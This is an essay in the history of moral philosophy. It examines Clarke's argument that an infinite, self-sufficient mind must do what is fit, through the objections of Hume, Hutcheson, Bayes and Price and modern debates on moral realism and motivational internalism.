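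Hume then turns to matters of fact and asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. You find passions, motives, decisions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you" until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. That feeling is a fact about the observer. He compares vice and virtue to colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day held to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects. At the end of the section he adds that moral writers pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Clarke's move from "God made us" to "we ought to worship God" is an example.

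Price would reject the division Hume starts from. He thinks the understanding can also grasp, by intuition, new ideas that could not come from comparing old ideas or from inference from experience. Rightness would then be a further feature of an action, distinct from the relations between a son and his father, that a mind sees when it understands those relations. Hume knew that his opponents talked this way and thought they were confused, because he held, in a footnote, that reason discovers only relations or matters of fact. But this is the point in dispute, and he asserts it here without argument. A reader who accepts his division will probably find the rest of his case convincing.

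### The oak and the sapling

In Hume's example of the trees, an oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. The oak caused the sapling's existence and the sapling caused the oak's destruction, just as when a child murders his parent. Everyone agrees that killing one's parent is a horrible crime, but nobody blames the sapling. If the relations are the same in both cases and only one is wrong, the wrongness cannot consist in the relations. Hume means the example to apply beyond his four demonstrable relations, which do not include cause and effect. If it works, it counts against any theory that identifies guilt with a relation like cause and effect.

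The obvious answer is that a sapling has no will. Hume replies that the will is only what causes the murder, as the laws of matter cause the oak's death, and that different causes can produce the same relations. This reply is weak because an intention has an object. The murderer aims at his father's death and knows whose death it is, while the sapling aims at nothing. The murder therefore involves a relation between the son's intention and his father that is absent from the oak's death. Price's definition of an action fits this answer. He meant a thinking being's decision, made for certain reasons and for some end, and not the outward movement, so two identical movements can be different actions. Clarke could say much the same. Sheridan (2007), in *The Metaphysical Morality of Francis Hutcheson*, notes that for Clarke fitness becomes a moral matter only with beings who can understand it and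 are free to act against it.

Hume then turns to animals, which do have appetite and will, for an argument he considers decisive. He says that incest is a crime in human beings but innocent in animals. His opponents might reply that animals lack the reason to perceive its wrongness. But reason can perceive the wrongness only if it already exists, so it is circular to explain the wrongness by someone's ability to perceive it. Of moral duties, Hume writes, "Reason must find them, and can never produce them". If the relations alone make incest wrong, then animals are guilty too, even though they don't know it.

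This argument is decisive against the view that an act becomes wrong because the agent can see that it is wrong, but a rationalist need not hold that view. Suppose two nurses each give a patient the same injection. One knows that the syringe contains poison, while the other has every reason to think it contains medicine. Only the first does wrong, because she knows about the poison, which is an ordinary fact. Reason contributes to her guilt by giving her this knowledge, and it doesn't also have to discover a wrongness already in the injection. Animals may be innocent for the same kind of reason, because they don't understand what they are doing or to whom.

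So the rationalists can meet both examples by describing the relevant relations more exactly. The examples then no longer refute premise 1, but this does not prove the premise. Even if an observer understands that the son knowingly and deliberately killed the man who brought him up, Hume can still ask what in this description reason recognises as wrong, beyond the fact that the killing happened. The rationalist has to say that one simply sees that it is wrong.

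The rationalists can also say that Hume's list of relations is incomplete, and it does look short. Price mentions that one thing can follow from another, which doesn't seem to be a resemblance, contrariety, degree or proportion. If reason can perceive this relation, Hume left out at least one, and perhaps others. Hume answers that he can't refute a relation until someone tells him what it is, and that arguing this way is "fighting in the dark". He also requires any candidate to hold only between acts of a mind and things outside it. Otherwise, either lifeless objects could be guilty or a person could commit crimes with no reference to the rest of the world. Duncan observes that this would exclude the relations Clarke appeals to, such as that between creator and creature. Intending someone's death comes closer to meeting the condition.

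This reply succeeds only in part. It shows that Hume has not proved that there is no moral relation, because he has not proved that his list of relations is complete. But the rationalists can name the missing relation only with the words "fit" and "right". Price held that these words cannot be defined, so he could only ask people to look again. If two superior minds looked and disagreed about what is fit, neither could show the other where it had gone wrong.

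### Hutcheson's moral sense

Hutcheson, who traced moral approval to a moral sense, asked what "fit" means before Hume did. *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* (Boeker, 2022) quotes him comparing this sense to taste. While our opinion of someone's motives stays the same, he wrote, we can no more change our approval than make honey bitter. He claimed to be explaining what Clarke's theory needed in order to make sense, not opposing it.

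Hutcheson starts from the fact that actions are fit for some ends and unfit for others. Compassion is fit for making people happy and unfit for making them miserable, and theft is the reverse. So "fit" cannot mean "right" unless one adds that the end is good. If that end serves a further end, one must ask whether the further end is good, and so on until one reaches something people want for its own sake. This ultimate end is not fit for anything else. If someone still calls it fit, Hutcheson asks what the word means. He says that if it expresses a simple idea, the idea must come from some sense, and if it expresses a complex one, Clarke must define it. Price's theory of the understanding is a reply to the claim about simple ideas, but it does not refute the rest of the argument. Hutcheson, as quoted by Sheridan, says that knowing what drugs or fire will do to people "equally puts it in one's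 Power to destroy Mankind, as to Preserve them".

Hutcheson treats the word "best" in the same way. Suppose we approve of pursuing the public good because it is best that everyone be happy. If "best" means morally best, the reason repeats what it was supposed to explain. If it means happiest, he asks why we should approve of everyone's happiness, and the only answer he finds is that we have a sense or affection that makes us do so.

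Gilbert Burnet, who argued with Hutcheson in the *London Journal* in 1725, wanted a further test of whether the moral sense was right. He wrote that without one he couldn't enjoy its pleasures, for fear that they were mistaken. Boeker gives Hutcheson's reply that reason also corrects mistakes about shape and colour, yet nobody infers that our ideas of them come from reason. This reply deals with particular errors, as when someone admires a generous gift and stops on learning that it was a bribe. But Burnet's worry also covers the moral sense as a whole. If a being took pleasure in cruelty as steadily as we dislike it, learning more about each cruel act would reveal no mistake for it to correct.

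Catharine Trotter Cockburn, who defended a version of Clarke's theory in the 1740s, objected that the moral sense could be only a blind instinct. She pointed out that when people reproach themselves, they believe they have broken some obligation, so the belief must come before the feeling. Boeker answers on Hutcheson's behalf that the sense is not blind, because it is directed at actions and the motives behind them. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer her objection, since guilt seems to include a thought about what one owed as well as an unpleasant feeling about what one did. Hutcheson would have to say that this thought came from the moral sense.

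If Hutcheson is right, a being could know every fact about human approval without sharing it. A woman born without a sense of smell might learn enough chemistry to predict which dishes will disgust other people, and how much, without ever feeling disgust herself. A superior mind could likewise know which actions human beings approve of, how strongly, and what in their nature makes them do so. Premise 2 would then be true in a sense that doesn't help Clarke, because the mind would know only which actions are fit by human standards. Hutcheson would have to say that this mind lacked only a feeling, whereas Price would say it had missed a truth.

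### The comparison with mathematics today

Philosophers still argue about Clarke's comparison. Moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks or feels, often point to mathematics as knowledge that doesn't come from the senses. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) asks how humans could have acquired such moral knowledge. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures inclined to look after their own children and return favours left more descendants than others did, which helps explain why most people now think they ought to do these things.

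Street puts a dilemma to the realist. If natural selection had no connection with the independent moral truths, only an extraordinary coincidence could have given us values that match them. The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not it is true that parents ought to care, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. She also thinks that careful reflection cannot remove the influence of selection, because people can test one value judgement only against others, which selection has also shaped. She concludes that realism is false and that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them.

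Her argument does not affect premise 2 for an infinite mind, which by definition knows every truth. It does weaken our grounds for premise 1. Clarke relied on cases that strike everyone as self-evident, and if Street is right, many of these would seem self-evident to us even if there were no fitnesses. The consequences are more serious for a finite superior mind. Better reasoning would help it draw conclusions from its values but not determine whether it had started from the right ones. On Street's own view, no values would be right independently of the mind's attitudes, and it could coherently value things that we find bizarre.

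Realists might object that her argument would cast doubt on arithmetic too. The usual reply is that natural selection favoured true beliefs about arithmetic, because someone who saw one lion go behind a bush and another follow, and concluded that no lions were there, would probably have been killed. Justin Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, argues that this reply fails. Survival depends on the fact that if one lion is behind the bush and a different one is too, there are two lions there. Logicians can state this fact without mentioning numbers, and it would be true even if numbers did not exist. So if natural selection casts doubt on independent moral truths, it casts similar doubt on independent mathematical ones.

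In his 2020 book, also called *Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane finds a difference that is less welcome to them. One of Price's examples of an unchangeable truth is that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. This is true in Euclid's geometry but false in other geometries that mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century, and all of them are legitimate as pure mathematics. Clarke-Doane suggests that much of mathematics may be like this, with many consistent theories, each true of its own objects. If so, it is easy to explain why mathematicians' beliefs are true, because a consistent theory could hardly fail to describe something.

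The same explanation works less well for ethics. Suppose there were many systems of moral truths, and breaking a certain promise was right according to one and wrong according to another. Someone who knew all this would still have to decide whether to break the promise. Clarke-Doane concludes that facts, even moral facts, do not settle what to do. A superior mind might then know every moral system completely, as it knows every geometry, but its knowledge would not settle which one to live by. Clarke would insist that only one system of fitnesses is true, but he would then lose the easy explanation of how anyone comes to know it and would have to answer Street.

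David Enoch (2010), in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, offers realists an answer. He assumes that survival is, on the whole, good. Natural selection has pushed people towards values that help them survive, so their values will tend to agree with the moral truth, even though that truth never influenced selection. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to explain how people know moral truths. He can reply that scientists also rely on eyesight when they study how reliable it is. This reply is enough to show that a realist's beliefs are coherent, but it gives someone who doubts all moral truths no reason to accept the assumption.

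Enoch's explanation also depends on history, because it covers only creatures whose values came from a process that favoured something good. An angel, or any other mind that acquired its values differently, would need a separate explanation, and skill in reasoning wouldn't provide one. If the process that formed it had favoured something worthless, such a mind might reason flawlessly from its values and end up further from the truth than a human who reasons badly.

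## Whether knowing what is right moves the will

Even if Clarke was right that some actions are fit in themselves and that an infinite mind knows which ones, his proof still depends on premise 3. There he claims, without argument, that this knowledge directs every intelligent being whose will is uncorrupted. If that is false, a mind could know everything about right and wrong and have no inclination to act on it.

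### Bayes's objection

*Divine Benevolence*, the 1731 pamphlet in which Bayes raised this difficulty, was published anonymously. One large American library catalogue attributes it to his father, Joshua Bayes, who was also a Presbyterian minister. Bellhouse (2004), in *The Reverend Thomas Bayes, FRS*, thinks Thomas probably wrote it, because Price names him as the author in his *Review*. Price was in a good position to know, since he was a friend of Thomas, who left £200 in his will for Price and another minister to share.

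Bayes objected that the rationalist proof gives an infinitely intelligent mind no reason to make anyone happy unless that mind is already benevolent. He would have been "extremely pleased" to see a proof that intelligence is enough, because he thought nothing could show God's goodness more strongly.

Part of this objection concerns premise 1, since Bayes doubts that "fit in itself" means anything. His reply to Balguy applies to premise 3. Balguy had argued that God does good to creatures because it is reasonable, not because God desires their happiness. Bayes replied that if God were "perfectly indifferent" to whether they were happy or miserable, God could have no reason to choose one over the other. He held that the motive for any action must be a desire for some end. If so, a mind could agree that kindness is fit and still do nothing kind until it had such a desire.

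Bayes left open whether intelligence and kindness are connected. He observed that people cannot help approving of kind actions. If this follows from their being intelligent, God must approve of kindness too. But human beings are also sociable, so their approval may come from that instead.

### Hutcheson's two kinds of reason

Three years earlier, Hutcheson had explained why intelligence might not be enough. His explanation appears in *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), the second half of *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*, and grew out of his exchange with Gilbert Burnet in the *London Journal*. According to Tilley's *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense* (2012), Burnet believed that reason can lead people to act even if the action satisfies no desire they already have. He regarded natural affections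 as "additional Motives". Hutcheson's reply, in a letter of 9 October 1725, contains his earliest discussion of exciting and justifying reasons, a distinction he credited to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius.

An exciting reason is a truth about an action that moves someone to do it. A man who loves luxury, for example, pursues wealth because it will buy him pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth about an action that makes people approve of it. People approve of a soldier who risks his life in a just war because doing so helps save his countrymen. Hutcheson holds that exciting reasons presuppose affections, meaning desires such as self-love and benevolence, and justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense.

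People often have a reason to approve of an action without a reason that moves them to act, or the reverse. We can approve of a brave act done before we were born, although we can no longer do anything about it. A tired man has a reason that moves him to sit down, but nobody thinks him virtuous for sitting. So even a proof that an infinite mind approves of kindness would not show that it acts kindly.

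Hutcheson's main argument that exciting reasons presuppose desires is a regress argument. The lover of luxury can say that he wants wealth because it brings pleasure, but he has no further truth to explain why he wants pleasure. If he had one, we could ask about that too, and the questions would go on forever unless they ended at something he simply wants. He might answer that he has an instinct to seek his own happiness. This is true, but Hutcheson says that the instinct moves him, not the truth about it. Similarly, it is true that rhubarb strengthens the stomach, but the rhubarb has this effect, not the proposition.

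Hutcheson then examines the truths that people give as reasons for pursuing the public good. One is that God pursues it. Someone who learns this still needs a reason to join in. If his reason is that God will make him happy for doing so, he acts from self-love. If it is that God has been good to him, he relies on an instinct to side with benefactors. If it is that God's ends are reasonable, we have to ask what reasons moved God. Hutcheson concludes that unless God's nature includes something like our kindest affections, God could hardly have had a reason to do anything.

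Hutcheson also noticed how much Clarke's proof depends on the word "wrong". Clarke says that God does what he knows to be fit because he has no wrong affections, and Hutcheson remarks that Clarke should have explained the word first. If a wrong affection is one that draws a mind away from what is fit, a mind without any may still have no motive to do what is fit.

The regress argument shows that reasons of the "because it leads to" kind must end at something a person wants for itself, but not that the person wanted it before making any judgement about it. A man might read about a famine in a country he has never heard of and find that he wants to help. Hutcheson would say that the news directed a benevolence he already had. Burnet could say that he saw he ought to help, and that seeing this created the desire. On both accounts he has the desire by the time he acts, and he behaves the same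 way.

It is unclear which account Clarke would have given. Some commentators think he held that moral perceptions move people by themselves, but Tilley finds the evidence "far from conclusive". If Clarke instead thought that these perceptions work through a standing desire to do what is fit, he could not answer Bayes without showing that an infinite mind has this desire.

### Hume's argument from motivation

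Hume argued against rationalism as a whole from the claim that reason alone never influences what people feel or do. Morals, he says, do influence both, so moral distinctions cannot come from reason, because "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive". His evidence for the influence of morals is ordinary experience, in which people often do things because they think it their duty and hold back from others because they think them unjust. He adds that if morality had no such influence, teaching it would be a waste of effort.

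Hume's argument that reason is inactive starts from the claim that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief is true if it agrees with the facts or with the relations between ideas. Passions, decisions and actions don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false, and they can't agree with reason or contradict it. Hume thinks reason can affect conduct only by showing us that something we would want exists, or by showing us how to get what we want. A man who sees a fruit in the distance may wrongly think it pleasant, or he may choose a bad way of reaching it. These are the only errors of reason he can make about it, and nobody would call him wicked for either.

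This argument about truth proves less than Hume needs. An action cannot contradict a belief as another belief can, but a belief might still cause an action without help from any earlier desire. Hume himself insists that only experience shows what causes what, so he can't rule this out in advance. But what we observe, as with the man who reads about the famine, usually fits both accounts.

Hume's evidence that morality influences people is also weaker than his conclusion requires. People do act from duty, but reason might discover the duty while a separate desire to do one's duty supplies the motive. A tide table, which is a product of reasoning, influences a fisherman in the same way, because he wants to catch fish. Hume's conclusion follows only if moral judgements move people without a separate desire, a claim many philosophers now reject.

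### Knowing virtue and conforming to it

Later in the same part of the *Treatise*, Hume gives an objection that would apply even if fitnesses existed and every rational mind perceived them: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." The rationalists believed that the fitnesses direct God's will at least as strongly as they direct the wills of good human beings. Hume replies that they must then prove that perceiving a fitness is necessarily connected to willing accordingly "in every well-disposed mind", however greatly those minds differ.

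Hume thinks nobody can prove this. The connection would be one of cause and effect, which we learn only by experience, and "this influence we ought never to extend beyond experience". We have met many human beings, so we know roughly how the thought of duty affects them, but we have no experience of infinite minds. This is a strong objection to anyone who argues from the human conscience to the divine will, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because we would also need experience of a very different mind to know that it wouldn't be moved by what is fit. Like Bayes, Hume shows that premise 3 lacks a proof, and leaves open whether it is true.

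Hume presumably used "well-disposed" to describe a mind with nothing wrong with it, which makes his demand substantive. If he meant a mind disposed to do what is right, the connection would hold trivially and the rationalists could easily meet the demand.

Clarke's premise 3 has the same double meaning, because it makes an exception for corrupted wills. If an uncorrupted will is one that follows what is fit, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 4 then means that a mind without needs or fears follows what is fit, which Bayes would doubt. If "uncorrupted" means only free from ignorance, greed and fear, premise 4 is easier to accept, but premise 3 needs the proof that Hume asked for.

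A rationalist can also argue that being drawn to an act is part of seeing that it is right, rather than an effect of seeing it. If so, we could know that the connection holds for any mind that sees this, however unfamiliar, just as we know without visiting another planet that any triangles there have three sides. Price held this view. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that when we are conscious that an action ought to be done, "it is not conceivable that we can remain uninfluenced".

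### Price's being with reason alone

To support this view, Price imagines a being that has reason but no instincts or inborn leanings. If Hutcheson is right, such a being would want nothing. Price believes it would love virtue to the extent that it understood virtue, and would want happiness for itself and for others. He thinks every intelligent mind must also want knowledge, because no such mind could see the prospect of endless discovery and be content with ignorance.

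He begins with the being's own happiness. He says it is a contradiction for a creature to know what happiness and misery are and not prefer happiness. No power could make a creature in agony like its state for its own sake, because the agony would then be pleasant. So people's knowledge of what happiness is explains why they want it, without any need for an instinct. If this is correct, at least one desire arises from understanding its object, and Hutcheson's theory has an exception.

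Price then asks whether it is credible that something in happiness makes this being seek it for itself, while nothing in happiness makes it approve of happiness for others. He says the being can see that other people's happiness matters as much to them as its own does to it, and that happiness is equally valuable in itself whoever has it. He compares "happiness is better than misery" with "the whole is greater than a part". Because "better" and "greater" both stand for simple ideas, he thinks it is as unreasonable to demand a definition of one as of the other. In his view, a mind that did not think happiness better than misery would be as grossly mistaken as one that thought a part as great as the whole.

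Price applies this to God. If "better" described only how human feelings work, he says, God's goodness would have no explanation. He expects some opponents to reply that God's existence has no explanation either. He answers that God's existence has the same explanation as all necessary truths, and so does God's benevolence, since it follows from the nature of happiness. Bayes had been content to argue that God is benevolent "without pretending to discover the reason why he is so", but Price believed he had found the reason.

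Price's case for self-love is persuasive, but it depends on what it is like to be in pain. It is hard to make sense of a creature that likes its own agony purely for what it is, but not of one that is content for someone else to be in agony, since cruel people are pleased by others' agony and indifferent people are untroubled by it. So the second half of Price's argument lacks the contradiction that supports the first.

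The being in Price's argument must also be able to feel pleasure and pain, as reason alone would give it no happiness of its own to prefer. Price seems to recognise this when he says that self-love is essential to beings that feel and suggests that benevolence is essential to beings that think. His argument reaches other people's happiness by starting from one's own, so it gives no reason to expect benevolence from a mind that understood everything about pleasure but could feel none.

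The step from "good for me" to "good, whoever has it" is the hardest to defend. A merchant can agree that his rival's profits are as good for the rival as his own are for him, and still try to win the rival's customers without being mistaken about profits. A selfish mind can treat happiness in the same way. Hutcheson had anticipated this step, and answered the claim that it is best for everyone to be happy by asking, "Good to whom?" He added that the truth that a hundred happinesses add up to more than one gives no motive to a being without concern for others, just as the truth that a hundred stones are more than one gives no motive to pile them up to a man who has no desire for heaps.

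Price could answer that the selfish mind's position is harder to defend than it looks. Someone who goes to the dentist today to prevent a toothache next month acts because of a pain he doesn't yet feel, so he can't dismiss another person's toothache merely because he doesn't feel it. He has to say that next month's pain matters because it will be his, and Price can ask why that should make a difference when everybody can say the same about their own pain. This makes selfishness look arbitrary, but not contradictory. Hutcheson can also explain the visit to the dentist by self-love, which he regards as an affection like benevolence, and he holds that no truth produces either of them.

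This argument is more of a problem for Bayes. Later in his pamphlet he says that a solitary being, if it were wise, would try to correct any inclination that reduced its own happiness, since nothing but that happiness could be worth choosing. So Bayes apparently believed that intelligence is enough to make a being look after itself. He then needs to explain why intelligence would lead a being to seek its own happiness and nobody else's. He could avoid the difficulty by agreeing with Hutcheson that even self-love must be present before reason has anything to work with.

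If Price is right that happiness is good whoever has it, a mind that denied this would be mistaken, but one that accepted it and did not care would have no false belief about happiness. Price therefore has to show that no such mind is possible. His comparison with "greater" doesn't help him, because someone can see that one heap is greater than another and want neither.

Price concedes that rational benevolence is much too weak in human beings, and says that God added compassion and parental fondness to make up for this. He thinks God gave us hunger for the same reason, since people would not eat regularly if they merely knew that they should. He also thinks that people rely less on instinct as they grow wiser, and that there may be countless orders of superior beings whom reason alone guides. But since, on his account, reason and instinct act together in human beings, we have no clear case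 of reason producing benevolence by itself, and human behaviour can't settle whether it could.

### Internalism and the amoralist

Philosophers now discuss premise 3 as a question about moral judgement. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists deny this. They can agree that nearly everyone who judges an act right has some inclination to do it, but they explain this by saying that nearly everyone wants to do what is right. In their view, someone without that desire could make the same judgement and feel no inclination.

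The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Price as an internalist. On its reading, he thinks it makes no sense to ask why I ought to do what I morally ought to do, because that is just asking why I ought to do what I ought to do. If I think I ought to do something, I think I have decisive reason to do it, and no rational creature can be wholly unmoved by that thought. Moral weakness may still keep people from acting on it, but they are then less than fully rational.

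Hume's argument needs internalism too, so internalism by itself can't decide between him and Price. Michael Smith (1994), in *The Moral Problem*, sets out three claims that are each plausible and hard to combine:

- Moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact.
- Whoever makes a moral judgement is, other things being equal, moved to act on it.
- Beliefs move people only together with desires, and no belief has to bring a desire with it.

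Hume's followers usually give up the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. Externalists give up the claim that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and Price denies that every belief needs a separate desire in order to motivate. If Price is right, a superior mind that knows what is right will have some motive to do it, whereas externalists think it could know this and not care. On Hume's view, a superior mind without feelings would make no moral judgements. So even if internalism is true, this mind could know every fact that reason can discover and still have no moral motive.

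The main argument for externalism is that we seem able to imagine an amoralist, someone who can say correctly what is right but is not moved by it at all. David Brink defends externalism partly on this ground in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). A retired magistrate, for example, might settle her neighbours' quarrels fairly and give good reasons for each decision, yet feel no reluctance when she has a chance to cheat one of them. If such a woman is possible, moral knowledge does not by itself guarantee a motive.

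Internalists answer that she isn't really making moral judgements. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use words like "good" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call good. This may be true of someone who repeats conventional opinions, but it is less convincing if the magistrate sometimes persuades all her neighbours that they are wrong about a case, as a superior mind might often do.

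Smith has a better reply, which compares the magistrate to someone blind from birth who uses an instrument to apply colour words as accurately as anyone else. We could still disagree about whether the blind person fully understood "red", so the accuracy of the magistrate's verdicts doesn't prove that she fully understands "right". An internalist may say that the magistrate lacks part of the knowledge, while an externalist says that she has the knowledge and lacks the motive. Price could add that an infinite mind lacks no knowledge and so can't be like the magistrate, but this assumes that there is more to know than which acts are right and why, and that whoever knew it would be moved by it.

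Smith also argues for internalism from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose I intend to vote for a libertarian party because I judge that I should. You persuade me that my values were mistaken and that I should vote for the social democrats. If I am a good and strong-willed person, I will now want to vote for them. Motives seem to follow moral judgements reliably in such people, and internalists can explain this simply by saying that the new judgement brings the new motive with it.

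When someone changes their mind about what is right and their motivation changes too, externalists have to explain the new motivation by a desire the person had all along to do what is right, whatever that might be. The new opinion redirected this desire. Smith thinks this gives a false picture of good people, who care directly about honesty and about the welfare of their family and friends. Someone who cared about these things only because it was right to do so would, in his view, be treating morality as a fetish.

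This objection works against anyone who has no other moral desire. But a good person might love her children for their own sake and also want to do right, much as someone can enjoy a walk and also want to stay healthy. The general desire to do right seems most useful in the kind of case Smith describes, when a person has just found that her values were mistaken and does not yet have new ones.

His argument also begins from good and strong-willed people, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain how they differ from others. But the rationalist has to prove that a superior mind would be good. Even if a good person's motives follow her judgements, this does not show that the motives of a mind whose wants are unknown would do the same.

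### Conditional internalism

Few philosophers now defend internalism without qualification, largely because depressed people seem to be counterexamples. A man may know that he ought to call his sick sister but be too depressed to feel any inclination to do it. He presumably still thinks he ought to. Internalists have therefore added conditions that protect the view from counterexamples by limiting which minds it applies to.

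| Form of internalism | What it claims | Apparent counterexamples it allows | What follows for a superior mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | A moral judgement always brings some motive | None | It has some motive to do what it judges right |
| Normal conditions | It does so in people who are psychologically normal | The depressed man | Nothing, unless human psychology is also normal for this mind |
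| Practical rationality | It does so in people who are practically rational | The depressed man, and an amoralist who is irrational | It has a motive, if being practically rational includes acting on moral judgements |
| Community | Most people in a community that makes moral judgements are moved by them | Any individual amoralist | Nothing about a single mind |

The community form is easy to defend because people would probably not have developed words for right and wrong if they had never been moved by thoughts of them. But the magistrate could live in a community that uses these words all her life without being moved by such thoughts, and so could a superior mind that had learned its moral words there.

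The version that appeals to normal conditions has a similar limit. Human beings may need to be depressed, exhausted or ill before a moral judgement fails to motivate them, but an angel might be indifferent to one while in perfect health by the standards of angels. Hume's warning against extending the lessons of experience beyond that experience applies here as much as it did to Clarke.

Smith himself defends the version in terms of practical rationality, on which someone who judges an act right is either moved to do it or practically irrational. This may seem more useful to the rationalists, since everyone agrees that a superior mind would reason well, but reasoning well usually means avoiding contradictions and choosing effective means, and an indifferent mind could do both. If practical rationality also includes acting on one's moral judgements, we can't call a mind practically rational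 until we know that it is disposed to act on them. This is the same difficulty that "uncorrupted" raises in premise 3.

Smith tries to avoid this by arguing that to judge an act right is roughly to judge that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A mind that made this judgement but didn't want to do the act would be inconsistent by its own standards. If he is right, a perfectly consistent mind would be moved by its moral judgements, whether or not it was kind or had any other good disposition. But what it was moved to do would depend on what it would want if it were fully rational. Unless a fully rational mind must want other people to be happy, its moral judgements might have nothing to do with kindness.

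Even unconditional internalism implies only that a mind has some motive to do what it judges right. Clarke's argument requires that this motive always prevail. Even the weakest motive would be enough in a mind that wanted nothing else. But Balguy's God also cared about order and beauty, and a mind with purposes of its own could be motivated to do what is right and still act on a stronger desire.

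## Whether a mind without needs or weakness could still do wrong

Clarke meant premise 4 to rule out stronger desires of this kind. He argued that a self-sufficient, all-powerful being has no want, fear or dependence that could corrupt its will, so nothing competes with its knowledge of what is fit. He assumed that anyone who knowingly does wrong does so out of need or weakness. Socrates had gone further and denied that anyone knowingly does wrong.

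### Acting against knowledge

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates tells Protagoras, a paid teacher of virtue, that most people think a man can know what is best and still do something else, because anger, pleasure, love or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. The two agree that this is a mistake, and Socrates sets out to explain what really happens when people say that pleasure overcame them.

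Socrates first asks why people call some pleasures bad. They point to the disease and poverty that follow, which are bad because they bring pain or prevent other pleasures. So they measure good only by pleasure. Suppose a man drinks too much, knowing that it is bad for him, because pleasure overcomes him. If pleasure is the good, we can say instead that he does what is bad because the good overcomes him, which sounds absurd. This can only mean that he accepts a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. Socrates thinks nobody who saw the two sizes correctly would do this. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the error. Being overcome by pleasure is therefore a kind of ignorance, and nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad.

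The argument works only if pleasure is the only good and people always want the most pleasure on balance. A drinker might say that he knows exactly how he will feel tomorrow and doesn't care enough tonight. But even if Socrates is right about the drinker, his argument is about what is bad for the person choosing. A thief who will never be caught makes no error of measurement unless stealing is bad for the thief. Socrates did believe that injustice harms the unjust, but Clarke's God is beyond all harm, so this argument gives such a being no reason to do right.

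In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' theory "evidently conflicts with experience", but he keeps part of it. In the next chapter, he distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk may know geometry without being able to use it, and Aristotle thinks that anger and sexual desire put people in a similar state by altering the body.

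Aristotle explains this with the two judgements that reasoning about action requires. One is general, such as that a person with bad teeth should avoid sweet things. The other is about a particular thing, such as that this cake is sweet. When someone puts the two together and nothing hinders him, he acts at once. But a man with bad teeth may also think that sweet things are pleasant. If he has an appetite for cake, it leads him to combine that thought with the judgement that this cake is sweet, and he eats it. He may say as he eats that he shouldn't, but this doesn't prove that he fully knows it. Drunk men recite the verses of Empedocles, and actors speak their lines, without having the thoughts the words express. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was right in one respect, since passion overpowers only the judgement about the particular thing, not knowledge in the strict sense.

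On this account, the knowledge of a mind without a body or appetites could never be asleep in this way, which supports premise 4. But Aristotle distinguishes the man with bad teeth from the profligate, who pursues the pleasure of the moment on principle, wrongly believing that one always should. Removing a mind's appetites would correct the first man's fault, but the mind could still have bad principles. Clarke relied on premise 2, that an infinite mind cannot mistake what is fit, to rule out bad principles.

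### Clarke's three sources of evil

Clarke was less optimistic about human beings than Socrates, holding that people do wrong knowingly because they are weak or corrupt. He traced all evil to ignorance, lack of power or a faulty will, and in *Proposition XII* he defined a faulty will as directly choosing to act against the known reason of things.

Suppose a ship's captain fails to rescue the crew of a sinking boat. He may not have seen their flare, he may have seen it but been unable to reach them through the storm, or he may have been able to reach them easily but sailed on because stopping would have cost him a day's pay. An all-knowing being would have seen the flare, and an all-powerful one could have reached the boat. Clarke argues that a being with everything it needs would not have the captain's motive in the third case, because stopping could not deprive it of anything it needed.

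This fits many vices well. A self-sufficient being would have no one better off to envy, no injury to avenge, no shortage to make it greedy and no danger to make it cowardly. Cruelty for entertainment is harder to explain. A rich Roman watching gladiators was not afraid, and would have lost very little if the show had closed. Clarke could reply that the Roman was bored and that boredom is a lack. Perhaps it is, but if we can redescribe every bad motive as a lack, we learn little from the claim that all bad motives come from lacks.

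Another problem arises from Clarke's view that God gives happiness to creatures out of fullness, having nothing to gain by it. If a being that needs nothing can still take an interest in making others happy, we need some reason why it could not take the same interest in making them miserable. Clarke's reason would be that the misery of the innocent is unfit and God knows it. This may be correct, but it depends on premise 3, that knowledge of what is fit directs an uncorrupted will, so God's self-sufficiency supports his conclusion less than Clarke supposed.

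The word "want" causes part of the trouble. When Clarke says that God has no want of anything, he uses the word in its older sense, meaning that God lacks nothing, but a modern reader may take him to mean that God desires nothing. A being that lacks nothing might still have aims, including bad ones. If it desired nothing, it would have no bad aims, but it would also have no good ones unless reason alone could supply them.

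### No motive to harm and a motive to help

In *Divine Benevolence*, Bayes argues that an infinitely wise and powerful being must be perfectly happy, so its interests can never conflict with those of its creatures. It therefore has no motive to harm them, and they have no reason to fear that it will. "Thus far, I think, the case is very plain," he writes. But he found it unproved that such a being would have a motive to help them, because he could see no connection between intelligence and kindness.

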